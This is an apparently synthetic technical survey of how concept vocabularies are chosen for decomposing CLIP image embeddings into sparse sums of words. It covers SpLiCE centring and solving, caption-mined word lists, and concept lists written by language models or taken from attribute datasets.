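# Choosing the word list for decomposing CLIP image embeddings into concepts

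## How an image embedding is written as a sum of words

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Both kinds of embedding belong to the same space, so a program can compare an image with a sentence directly. Embeddings are useful for sorting and searching images, but people cannot tell what the individual numbers mean. Several methods therefore rewrite an image embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of ordinary words, such as "dog" and "beach". This sum is called a decomposition, and it can only include words from a list chosen in advance, called the concept vocabulary.

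### The shared space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. A batch of N images and their N texts has N² possible pairings, but only N of them match an image with its own text. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the matching pairs and lower that of the others. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

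This is enough to classify images with no further training. Radford and colleagues embedded the names of all the classes in a dataset and assigned each image the class whose text vector was closest to the image's vector. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of images assigned the right class. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Since the class name closest to a photograph is usually the right one, it is reasonable to hope that a few text vectors could together account for most of what a photograph's vector encodes.

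Researchers had tied image models to named concepts before CLIP. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which a classifier first scores an image on concepts that people have specified, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Its bird classifier scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, before choosing among 200 species, and its knee x-ray model scored ten clinical variables, including bone spurs, before making its prediction. A user can correct one score and see the prediction change. Training these models requires images with concept labels. A decomposition needs no such labels and predicts no class, since its target is the image vector itself, but it depends just as much on a list of concepts chosen in advance.

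### From a word list to atoms

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpLiCE, the method that most later work on decomposition starts from. SpLiCE first passes every entry of the vocabulary (in the paper, frequent terms from web image captions) through CLIP's text encoder. The geometry of CLIP's space makes it hard to find a weight for each entry directly from these embeddings.

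Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, which they called the modality gap. For 5,000 images and their captions, with all vectors scaled to length 1, the centre of the image vectors was 0.82 away from the centre of the text vectors. Vectors within each region also point in similar directions. Two captions picked at random had an average cosine similarity of 0.51, even though most such pairs are unrelated. Text vectors therefore form a narrow cone, and any sum of them with positive weights stays inside that cone, while the image vector lies outside it.

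SpLiCE deals with this by subtracting an average on each side. From the image vector it subtracts a mean image vector, which Bhalla and colleagues computed once over the training photographs of MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. From each word's text vector it subtracts the mean of all the text vectors in the vocabulary. It then rescales everything to length one. What remains of a word after these steps is its atom:

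atom of entry j = (c_j − μ) / ‖c_j − μ‖, with μ = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_M) / M

Here c_j is the text vector of entry j, M is the number of entries, and the double bars stand for length. After this treatment, the average similarities on MSCOCO between images, between captions, and between images and captions all fall to about zero. Bhalla and colleagues also decomposed the mean image vector to see what subtracting it removes. The resulting words were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which fit photographs in general. When they left out the centring, results got worse on every measure they tried.

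It is less certain that subtracting a mean is enough. Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random initialization of the two encoders, which creates a gap that training then preserves. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap appears even in a simulation that removes such causes, and attributes it to the contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews these and other explanations and concludes that a mechanistic account is still lacking. It also cites evidence that image and text vectors lie on differently shaped ellipsoidal shells. Subtracting a mean moves a cloud of points without changing its shape, so this difference would remain after centring.

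The vocabulary mean is an average over the chosen word list, so replacing the list moves every atom, including the atoms of words that both lists contain. The image mean does not change. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the text vector of "dog" is (0.8, 0.6), that of "car" is (0.8, −0.6) and that of "wolf" is (0.6, 0.8). If the vocabulary is "dog" and "car", the mean is (0.8, 0) and the atom for "dog" is (0, 1). If it is "dog" and "wolf", the mean is (0.7, 0.7) and the atom for "dog" is (0.71, −0.71). The atom has turned by 135 degrees, although the word and the CLIP model are the same, because centring keeps what distinguishes a word from the rest of its list, and "dog" differs from "car" in other ways than it differs from "wolf".

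Two-word lists exaggerate the effect. In a list of 10,000 entries, swapping one word for another moves the mean by at most 0.0002. Replacing a general list with a few hundred bird attributes moves it much more, because the new mean contains whatever all phrases about birds have in common. Subtracting the mean removes this shared component from every atom, but the image vector keeps it because it is centred using the mean of everyday MSCOCO photographs.

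### Solving for the weights

Let C be the matrix whose columns are the atoms, z the centred and rescaled image vector, and w the list of weights, one for each vocabulary entry. Ideally one would find the fewest words whose weighted sum points almost the same way as z. The number of entries with non-zero weight is the sparsity of the decomposition. Minimising it exactly is a hard search over combinations of words, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier, convex problem in its place:

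minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight at least 0

The first term is the squared distance between the sum of words and the image vector. For two vectors of length one, this squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so making it small makes the cosine large. The second term is the sum of the weights multiplied by 2λ, where λ is set by the user. A word gets a weight of exactly zero if including it would reduce the first term by less than it would increase the second.

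Suppose, for example, that the image vector is z = (0.8, 0.6, 0), the atom for "dog" is (1, 0, 0), the atom for "beach" is (0, 1, 0), and λ = 0.2. The list is complete for this picture because "dog" and "beach" together account for all of z. Since the atoms are at right angles, we can find each word's weight separately. If s is a word's similarity to the image, its weight w contributes w² − 2sw + 2λw to the total, which is smallest at w = s − λ (or at zero, if s is below λ). "Dog" has similarity 0.8 and gets weight 0.6, while "beach" has similarity 0.6 and gets weight 0.4. A word along the third axis, such as "piano", would have similarity 0 and get weight 0.

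The weights 0.8 and 0.6 rebuild z exactly, but their objective value is 0.56, all of it from the penalty. The solution, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, has a lower value of 0.48. Its sum, (0.6, 0.4, 0), is shorter than z and points slightly more towards "dog", and its cosine similarity with z is 0.998. To return to an ordinary CLIP vector, SpLiCE rescales the sum to length one, adds the image mean back and rescales again. The reconstruction cosine is the cosine similarity between this rebuilt vector and the original image vector.

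The weights depend on λ as well as on the image, so they are not shares of the picture. In z, "dog" and "beach" are in the ratio 4 to 3. For the same image, the ratio of their weights is 3 to 2 at λ = 0.2 and 3 to 1 at λ = 0.5, and at λ = 0.7 the weight of "beach" is zero.

Real atoms are not at right angles either. A space of 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular vectors, and a vocabulary may have 10,000 entries or more. For a word that ends up with a positive weight, the rule then becomes

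weight of word i = (similarity of word i to the image) − λ − (the sum, over every other chosen word j, of weight j × similarity of atoms i and j)

so a word loses weight to chosen words that resemble it. The weight of "dog" depends on what else the list offers, quite apart from the shift in the mean.

Other researchers have kept this scheme and changed parts of it. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies the same centred dictionary and penalty to embeddings of geographical locations. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) follows SpLiCE's treatment of the modality gap to decompose directions within CLIP's own weights. It also describes a greedy solver with no penalty, which repeatedly picks the word most similar to what is still unexplained, refits the weights of all the words chosen so far, and subtracts their weighted sum from the embedding. On the picture of the dog, this solver would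 pick "dog", then "beach", and stop with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The choice of solver changes the weights, but either solver can pick words only from the list.

### Why positive weights, and why so few words

When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the cosine between the sum and the image vector rose only marginally, and the selected words matched human captions less well. One reason is that people seldom describe a picture by what it lacks. Another is that a negative weight on a word has no dependable meaning in CLIP. A weight of −0.3 on "wet" could be read as "dry" only if the vectors for the two words pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it. Putting "not" in front of a word also changed its vector's direction relatively little, with a cosine of 0.87 before centring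 and 0.61 after.

The number of words is limited by how many concepts readers can handle. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people recruited online to work with explanations of varying length. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, and 56.8% when it used 32. Scores varied between people by about 25 points either way, so the figures do not mark a sharp threshold, but most participants also wanted no more than 32 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues cite this study and recommend 10 to 30 words per image. In most of their experiments, a λ of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 words.

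In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) decomposed the text vectors of classification prompts over 10,000 caption words. With a much weaker penalty (λ = 0.01), they reached a reconstruction cosine of 0.98 with about 450 words per prompt, which they acknowledge is not a concise explanation. The limit on words applies to each decomposition and doesn't restrict the size of the vocabulary, so SpLiCE can offer thousands of entries and still return a list short enough for a person to take in.

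### When a short sum of words exists

The solver returns an answer for any image and any list, whether or not a good one exists. Bhalla and colleagues therefore set out conditions under which an image vector really is a short sum of word vectors. They picture each image as the product of a set of concepts, each present in some amount of zero or more, together with a remainder that has no semantic content, such as lighting or camera angle. Their main text lists four conditions:

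1. Only a few concepts are present in any one image.
2. CLIP's encoders ignore the non-semantic remainder.
3. The encoders are linear in the concepts, so that the vector for a dog on a beach is the vector for the dog plus the vector for the beach, each in its amount.
4. The same concepts give the same vector whether they arrive as an image or as text.

The proof in the appendix takes a few lines. Conditions 2 and 3 turn the image vector into a sum of image vectors for single concepts, condition 1 keeps that sum short, and condition 4 replaces each concept's image vector with its text vector. At this point there are still no words in the sum. It contains "the text vector of concept i", and a concept is not something that one can type into a text encoder. To finish, the proof invokes an "Assumption 5" that is missing from the list of four: the text vector of each concept is the text vector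 of an individual word. (An earlier version of the paper did state this openly, as a property of its own.)

The four listed conditions concern images and CLIP, and they are shaky. Bhalla and colleagues attribute their often poor reconstruction cosines to a failure of the second, and their evidence for the third comes from a toy setting. The modality gap contradicts the fourth, and centring is an attempt to correct this. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) argue that centring is not enough, because image and text vectors have different geometries that rule out a full reconstruction from words. Their own method aims only to preserve similarities between images when converting them into concepts. If they are right, even an ideal vocabulary would leave part of every image vector unexplained.

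The fifth condition is about the vocabulary, and anyone who adopts a particular list assumes that it holds. It can fail because a concept has no entry in the list. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) describes the sums that a set of atoms can form with non-negative weights as a cone, and a direction is recoverable only if it lies inside that cone. If "beach" were missing from the list in the example above, the 0.6 of z along that axis would have to be assigned to another word or left out of the sum.

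An entry in the word list can also have the wrong vector. Radford and colleagues noticed that ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and that a text encoder given only the word "crane" cannot distinguish them. They also noticed that CLIP's training texts are usually full sentences and rarely single words. Putting the class name into the phrase "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. The gain is small, but only the words around the name changed, so the bare word's vector did not already match the concept's.

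## Mining words and phrases from image captions

A decomposition can only be complete if the vocabulary has an entry for every concept in the image, and nobody has a list of all such concepts. An easily obtained substitute is the text that people have already attached to pictures. A program can build a caption-mined vocabulary by counting the words in millions of captions and keeping the common ones. SpLiCE uses such a list, and Peirone and colleagues also mined their lists from captions, because the approach is simple and scales well.

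### From web captions to 15,000 entries

Bhalla and colleagues took their words from LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million images with captions from the web. LAION, the organisation that built it, used CLIP to filter out pairs whose image and text did not match. The captions are alt text, which web page authors add to images for readers who cannot see them.

The first step is to count how often each word and each bigram (two neighbouring words, such as "birthday party") occurs in the captions. Bhalla and colleagues define a concept as something that one or two words can express, so they count nothing longer. This keeps every entry short enough to read at a glance but excludes names such as "American Staffordshire terrier".

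Next, Bhalla and colleagues drop captions flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The filter removes whole captions, so a word stays on the list if it is common enough in the remaining ones, as "bra" and "underwear" were. "Bra" was among the ten most common concepts when they decomposed the class "woman" in CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. Words that occur mainly in flagged captions are the most likely to disappear, which matters to anyone who uses decompositions to look for sexual or otherwise unsafe images.

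The third step removes near-duplicates until no two entries have text vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. If two vectors point in almost the same direction, the solver can shift weight between them with little effect on the result, so their individual weights are hard to interpret. Plurals and spelling variants are obvious candidates for removal. The paper does not specify which member of a pair stays.

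A threshold of 0.9 is less strict in CLIP than it sounds, because even unrelated texts have similar vectors. Bhalla and colleagues do not state whether they pruned before or after centring, but if they did it before, we can estimate what the threshold means for the atoms. Let m be the average cosine between two entries of the list. Subtracting the mean removes roughly m from the similarity of any two entries and from the squared length of each, so

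cosine after centring ≈ (cosine before centring − m) / (1 − m)

Centring lowered the average cosine of antonym pairs from 0.72 to 0.14, which gives m ≈ 0.67. With that value, the formula converts the cosine of 0.87 between a word and its negation to about 0.6, close to the measured 0.61, and the threshold of 0.9 to about 0.7. A vocabulary's coherence is the largest cosine between any two of its atoms, so the coherence of SpLiCE's list would be roughly 0.7, though individual pairs can depart from this average relation.

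This pruning leaves many related terms in place. Peirone and colleagues sorted the LAION vocabulary into 120 clusters of similar entries, with a median size of about 110. One cluster contained "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry", and another contained "staring", "gazing" and "observing". The pruning may also remove words that SpLiCE needs. The cosines of the antonym pairs had a standard deviation of 0.11, so a few pairs probably exceed 0.9 and lose one member. Bhalla and colleagues want both opposites on the list because they do not allow negative weights.

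The fourth step applies only to bigrams. It removes a phrase if the phrase's vector has a cosine above 0.9 with the average of its two words' vectors, because the solver can already build the phrase from those words. Suppose the vectors of "red" and "car" have a cosine of 0.7 with each other, and the vector of "red car" has a cosine of 0.85 with each of them. The phrase passes the third step, since 0.85 is below 0.9. The average of the two word vectors has length √((1 + 0.7)/2) = 0.92, so its cosine with the phrase is 0.85/0.92 = 0.92, and the fourth step removes "red car". Some plain combinations of adjective and noun remain in the list. For example, "black dog" appears in SpLiCE's decomposition of ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, so CLIP's vector for the phrase must differ noticeably from a blend of "black" and "dog".

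Finally, Bhalla and colleagues keep the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common bigrams that remain. They rank the two groups separately. A joint ranking would favour single words, because a bigram can never be more common than either of its words. They make this selection after pruning, so each discarded duplicate leaves room for a rarer term.

The paper is inconsistent about the source of the captions. Its description of the method gives LAION-400M, while its section on limitations gives LAION-5B, a later collection of more than five billion pairs. Peirone and colleagues, who reuse a LAION list of 15,000 entries, cite LAION-5B for it. Very common words would probably be on the list whichever collection was used, but the choice could easily change which terms near the cut-off are included. Anyone reproducing a SpLiCE result should therefore start from the original word list rather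 than a new count.

Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary in the same way from MSCOCO, whose captions were written specifically to describe the pictures. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) computes the text mean over the 13,000 most frequent words in MSCOCO captions, then subtracts it from the vectors of a separate set of concepts used in its explanations. A researcher can therefore add or remove concepts without changing the atoms of those that remain, which SpLiCE's own centring does not allow.

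### Parsing noun phrases instead of counting words

A list of frequent terms contains few specific ones. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain and classify images from any field without training on them, so they could not know which specific terms they would need. They used a grammatical parser to extract the noun phrases from four sets of captions, which produced about 20 million phrases. Flickr30K has everyday photographs that people described for research. CC3M and CC12M contain about 3 million and 12 million images with alt text, and YFCC15M has text that users of the photo-sharing site Flickr attached to their own pictures.

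The appendix describes three filters, adapted from an earlier method whose concept lists came from a language model. They remove phrases that are too long, too similar to one another and, optionally, too similar to the names of the classes to be predicted. The original version of the second filter compares every pair of phrases, which is impractical at this scale. A list of 15,000 entries has about 112 million pairs, but 20 million phrases have 200 trillion. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore compare each phrase only with its 64 nearest neighbours, which cuts the number of comparisons to about 1.3 billion. Some duplicates can remain in crowded parts of the space, where a phrase may have hundreds of close variants.

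About 5 million phrases remained. The paper gives no numerical cutoff for "too long" or "too similar", so readers cannot rebuild the list exactly. The reported sizes also suggest that whether the approximate filter keeps a phrase depends on the other phrases in the pool. The four sources yield about 5.01 million phrases in total when filtered separately, but the merged list has 5.12 million, so it must include phrases that the filter removed when it processed the sources one at a time.

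The sources also differ in how many phrases they yield. CC12M has about four times as many captions as CC3M but yields almost fourteen times as many phrases (2.58 million against 186,000). New phrases usually become rarer as a caption set grows, so size alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A better explanation is the editing of CC3M's captions, which carries over into any word list mined from them. The makers of CC3M cleaned the captions heavily and replaced many specific names with general terms, such as "actor" for an actor's name.

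None of the filters depends on frequency, so a phrase that occurs once in tens of millions of captions can enter the vocabulary. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the method selected "white wheaten dog", "beige blanket coat" and "cosy doggy jumper". SpLiCE's vocabulary could not include any of these phrases, however common, because each has three words. They are more informative than "dog" and "coat", although the meaning of "wheaten dog" may be unclear to a reader.

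Running a sparse regression over 5 million atoms for every image is impractical. Yamaguchi and colleagues first retrieve the 2,048 phrases whose text vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the image vector, then run the regression on those alone. In their timing, retrieval took about 5 milliseconds per image and the regression about 49. The working vocabulary therefore differs for each image, and its phrases resemble the image and often one another, which leaves more of the synonym removal to the regression.

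Parsing for noun phrases also excludes standalone verbs and adjectives. An adjective can enter only as part of a phrase, as "white" does above, whereas SpLiCE's list allows "silver" and "staring". The loss may be modest, because when Bhalla and colleagues labelled the words in their decompositions by part of speech, nouns were by far the most common on every dataset they tried, and the few verbs and adjectives had smaller weights. They suggest that a noun often already conveys what other words would add, as "lemon" conveys both "yellow" and "fruit".

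### Captions written for the images at hand

Web captions are general and may miss what is typical of a particular dataset. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (Hoang-Xuan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced EXPLAIN-R, which expresses a CLIP embedding through concepts evident in the image. Its vocabulary comes from captions that a separate model writes for the dataset's own images. According to Peirone and colleagues, who reran the method for comparison, the captioning model BLIP-2 writes ten captions for each ImageNet image, and the vocabulary consists of the terms in those captions, excluding the rare and the very common ones. The ImageNet list has 18,490 entries.

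Peirone and colleagues also adapted EXPLAIN-R to video, using frequency limits that they say follow the original protocol. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and kept those that occurred in at least three captions but no more than 10% of them, which left 10,990 terms. Captioning eight frames from each of 3.8 million clips took about 3,000 hours of GPU time, so this approach needs much more compute than counting words in existing text.

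Both limits can have side effects on ImageNet. With ten captions per image, a word can reach the minimum of three from a single picture, so an error that the captioning model repeats about one photograph can add a word to the vocabulary. The upper limit removes words like "a" and "photo", which don't help distinguish one image from another, but it can also remove the word for a dataset's main subject. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog. If the captions of those images regularly include "dog", the word will be in more than a tenth of all captions and will be removed. SpLiCE's published recipe can instead keep uninformative words, because it has no upper limit and no step for removing function words or generic photographic terms.

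A captioning model is unlikely to produce shop slogans or stray web-page text, so its output is cleaner than alt text. But the vocabulary is then limited to concepts that the model writes, even if CLIP encodes many others. EXPLAIN-R also uses the captions as evidence of what is in the image, setting a concept's initial score to the share of the image's captions that contain it. Peirone and colleagues object that this brings in another model's view of the image, when the aim is to find out what CLIP itself represents. When they replaced the caption evidence with similarities from CLIP's own embeddings, EXPLAIN-R improved on several benchmarks. They didn't change the vocabulary, so this result doesn't show whether captions are a good source of words.

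People can write the captions instead. For their video experiments, Peirone and colleagues used EgoClip, a set of 3.8 million short clips of daily activities that annotators had described. They kept the most frequent quarter of the verbs and nouns, about 2,100 terms. The list needs verbs because the clips show people doing things. A smaller version, with 700 entries, follows the dataset's taxonomy, in which "brush", "dust", "mop" and "scrub" all become "clean". Few datasets come with millions of human descriptions, which is presumably why Hoang-Xuan and colleagues used a captioning model.

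### The case for mined words

Bhalla and colleagues chose web captions mainly because CLIP has no particular task. People use the same embeddings to sort holiday photographs and to search for products, so a vocabulary made for one task would leave out concepts useful for another. The researchers wanted a list that covered everything CLIP could have learned, so they turned to the text it was trained on. They describe LAION-400M as the training data of most CLIP variants.

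LAION captions are the actual training text for some CLIP models but only a substitute for others. The main SpLiCE experiments use a model from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation whose models were trained on public data. By default, Yamaguchi and colleagues used OpenAI's original models, which were trained on a different collection that Radford and colleagues assembled themselves. LAION captions are probably a good substitute for the text in that collection, since both collections come from the internet and CLIP helped to select LAION's pairs, but we can't determine the word frequencies of OpenAI's collection from them.

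The vocabulary also probably does not have to come from the training data. Bhalla and colleagues found that 10,000 words from MSCOCO worked almost exactly as well on CIFAR100 as 10,000 from LAION, although MSCOCO is far smaller. The test involved everyday objects, which both sets of captions mention often, so it gives little guidance on medical scans or satellite images, where the two lists might have very different gaps.

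Another argument for mining is that it requires little human judgement. A list written by an expert or a language model contains what its writer expected to matter. A frequency count can turn up words that nobody expected, and these can expose CLIP's mistakes. SpLiCE's decompositions of ImageNet's kimono class gave "doll" as the seventh most common concept, although every photograph showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. Someone listing concepts for kimonos might have written "silk", "sleeve" and "sash" but left out "doll", and so missed the association.

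Mining still requires someone to choose the similarity threshold, the maximum length of a phrase, the number of places reserved for bigrams and the definition of an unsafe caption. These choices apply to all words rather than to particular concepts, so they are less likely to reflect what the researcher hopes to find, but they still determine which words are available. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that biased language in the captions can resurface in explanations and recommend cleaning the source with a tool that detects toxic text, though none of the three filters in their recipe does this.

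### What a frequency count measures

The main objection to choosing words by frequency is that it measures what people write online, which only partly matches what their pictures show. Someone who posts a holiday photograph names the town but doesn't mention the sky. A shop's caption gives the brand and the delivery terms. Captions on photo-sharing sites often consist of tags, and a program that counts neighbouring words will treat two adjacent tags as a phrase. This is probably why SpLiCE's list includes "blackandwhite bw", which is two tags with the same meaning. The entry "last post", which appeared in the decomposition of the mean image, looks like a link from a blog or forum.

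Such entries turn up in explanations. Peirone and colleagues used a caption-mined vocabulary to list the most active concepts for several ImageNet classes. The strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", followed by "flower delivery", "bike" and "fast delivery". Volcanoes activated "chile" and "indonesia". Cassette players, digital clocks and oscilloscopes all activated "casio g". This is presumably "Casio G-Shock", a brand of watch, cut off by the two-word limit.

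Whether these are faults depends on what one wants to explain. "Tokyo" is a guess about where the picture was taken, but a decomposition describes CLIP's embedding, not the picture itself. If CLIP has learned to associate rickshaws with Tokyo, the embedding may well contain that association, and removing place names from the vocabulary would hide it without removing it from the model. "Casio g" is harder to defend. Peirone and colleagues note that it often appears for devices with digital displays, whether or not they are watches, so the brand name seems to stand for a visible feature that "digital display" would describe more clearly.

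A brand can also be visible in the image. SpLiCE's fifth most common concept for the class "face powder" was "benefit", which Bhalla and colleagues point out is a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the images. The concept is correct, but a reader who does not know the brand will take it for the ordinary noun. A word count combines all the senses of a word, so the vocabulary has a single atom for all of them.

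Counting words in general English would not solve this. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used the 20,000 most common English words as its concept set and reports that class names were sometimes linked to the wrong concepts. The class "drake", a kind of duck, was linked to "Rihanna", "Robbie" and "lyric" because the text encoder associated the word more strongly with the musician Drake than with the duck. The mistake begins with the encoder, but it also requires a vocabulary that includes celebrity names, as a list of common words does.

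One can also use caption frequency to measure how much training text there was for each concept on a list chosen by other means. *How AI Models Count and Match Concepts in Images and Text* took its concepts from 27 test datasets for classification, retrieval and image generation. The researchers dropped nouns that occurred in fewer than five test samples, since these tended to be ambiguous or irrelevant, which left 4,029 concepts. They then searched the captions of CLIP-style training sets for each one. To make the search fast, they tagged the nouns in every caption, reduced them to their dictionary forms and built an index from each noun to the captions that contain it.

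The same kind of index would help someone clean up a mined vocabulary, because they could look up the captions a puzzling entry came from. For "benefit", reading a few dozen captions would probably be enough to tell whether the word comes mostly from cosmetics shops or from charity concerts.

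## Lists written by language models and lists taken from attribute datasets

People who post a photograph of a sparrow rarely mention the stripes on its head, so a vocabulary drawn from captions may not include them. A researcher can fill such gaps by asking a language model what a sparrow looks like, or by taking the attributes defined to label a bird dataset. Most of these lists come from work on concept bottleneck models, and a list that works well for classification may work less well for decomposing a whole image embedding.

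### Three questions about every class

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that much later work follows. It aimed to build concept bottleneck models without experts or concept labels. For each class name in a dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues used three prompts to ask OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses, meaning broader categories such as "fish" for "tench". Each prompt included two worked examples to show the format. When asked for the features of a scuba diver, GPT-3 listed "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank", among others. Oikarinen and colleagues ran every prompt twice and pooled the answers for all classes.

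They then applied five filters. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these reduced 177 concepts to 142:

| Filter | A concept goes if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Class names | its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a cat", "a plane", "vehicle" | 164 |
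| Duplicates | its similarity to a concept already kept is above 0.9 | "the ocean" (like "the sea"), "a street" (like "a road") | 154 |
| Presence in the data | its five best-matching images have an average CLIP similarity below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "long legs" | 147 |
| Learnability | the trained model cannot reproduce CLIP's scores for it well enough | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" | 142 |

The second and third filters combine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a separate sentence encoder. On ImageNet, the five filters together cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. The duplicate filter has the largest effect there, and 6,515 concepts remain without it.

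The filters also deleted some useful concepts. The duplicate filter dropped both "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" because each resembled "a large body", so the list lost a difference between a truck and a horse. The presence filter removed "legs", although CIFAR-10 contains horses, deer and dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues note that CLIP responds weakly to such low-resolution images, so this filter tests which concepts CLIP recognises in the images and may remove others that are also there. That is a reasonable test for a list meant to explain CLIP, but it makes the list depend on one model and one set of images.

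Filtering out class names makes sense only for a classifier, because citing the concept "cat" doesn't explain why an image was classified as a cat. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model on the unfiltered list, its three most heavily weighted concepts for the class "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". In a decomposition, however, "cat" is often the best single word for a picture of a cat. Anyone reusing a filtered list for decomposition should put such words back, or the solver will have to represent the cat with words like "whiskers" and "fur".

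### Choosing concepts that tell classes apart

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) introduced LaBo in *Language in a Bottle*. LaBo collects far more text and then selects from it. They used five prompts about a class's look, colour, pattern and shape to get 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, for about 20 cents per class. They trained a smaller language model on 500 annotated sentences and used it to split GPT-3's sentences into short concepts. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". A program replaced any remaining class name with a general term, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" became "leaves of the flower".

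LaBo then picks a fixed number of concepts for each class, 50 by default, which makes 10,000 for the 200 species in the bird dataset CUB. It looks for the set C of concepts, out of all candidates S for that class, with the highest value of

α × (sum of D(c) over the concepts c in C) + β × (sum, over every candidate in S, of its similarity to the nearest concept in C)

The first sum measures how well the chosen concepts discriminate between classes. To compute D(c), LaBo takes the average CLIP similarity between concept c and the training images of each class, divides each average by their total to get a share p for each class, and sums p × log p over the classes. The result is highest when one class has the whole share and lowest when all classes have equal shares. The second sum measures coverage. It is large when every candidate is similar to at least one chosen concept, which discourages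 choosing the same feature twice. α and β weight the two sums, and a greedy procedure adds whichever concept raises the total most until the set is full.

Suppose there are four species, and "red head" has an average similarity of 0.30 to photographs of one species and 0.20 to those of each of the other three. The shares are 0.33 for the first species and 0.22 for each of the others, and D is −1.37. "Perched on a branch" might have a similarity of 0.30 to all four, because nearly all the birds are on branches. Its shares are 0.25 each, and D is −1.39, the lowest possible value with four classes. The phrase fits more of the photographs than "red head" does, but it gets the worst score because it doesn't help tell the species apart. It can still enter the list through the coverage term, but only if GPT-3 proposed it as a feature of some species.

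Lists built from class names all favour features that distinguish the classes, even without a selection step. A model asked how to recognise a woodpecker describes what distinguishes woodpeckers and is unlikely to mention the feeder, the snow or the blurred garden behind the bird. Asking for things commonly seen around a class partly compensates for this, but for CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues asked only for important features. Their ImageNet list is much broader because it combines the features and surroundings of a thousand classes. A list built from a narrow set of classes may have no entries for much of what CLIP encodes about a photograph.

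A classifier can also use the absence of a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues' Label-free CBM recognised a red-headed woodpecker partly from "a red head" and partly from the absence of "a rosy breast". SpLiCE allows no negative weights, so it cannot use that absence as evidence. Centring strengthens this bias against absent concepts because it removes what the bird features on the list have in common.

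### The recipe in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since changed the language model more than the procedure. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used the same three prompts with GPT-3.5 and applied the first three filters at the same thresholds. Their lists range from 143 concepts for CIFAR-10 to 4,751 for ImageNet. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories, then prompts for features and surroundings at both levels. This produces one list for the specific classes and another for the broad ones.

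Specialised images need a different CLIP model as well as different words. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the recipe to chest X-rays, with concepts from GPT-4o and filters based on a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It allows concepts of up to 50 characters, presumably because clinical findings have longer names, and keeps any concept with a similarity of at least 0.2 to at least one training image. Oikarinen and colleagues had warned that their method might do poorly on medical data, where ordinary CLIP is weak, and recommended using expert labels if they exist.

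All of these methods need a list of classes to ask about, and CLIP doesn't have one. Shi and colleagues wanted one model that could handle classes not specified in advance, so they used SpLiCE's list of 15,000 entries mined from captions instead.

### Features that no photograph can show

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) looked through published bird vocabularies in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* and found many entries that a photograph cannot show. Label-free CBM's list includes "loud, rasping voice" and "a loud, harsh cry", and LaBo's includes "song is a trill" and "cawing can be quite loud and annoying". Other entries have nothing to do with birds, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond, and a note that something was named after the painter Grandma Moses. These entries were still in the lists after filtering.

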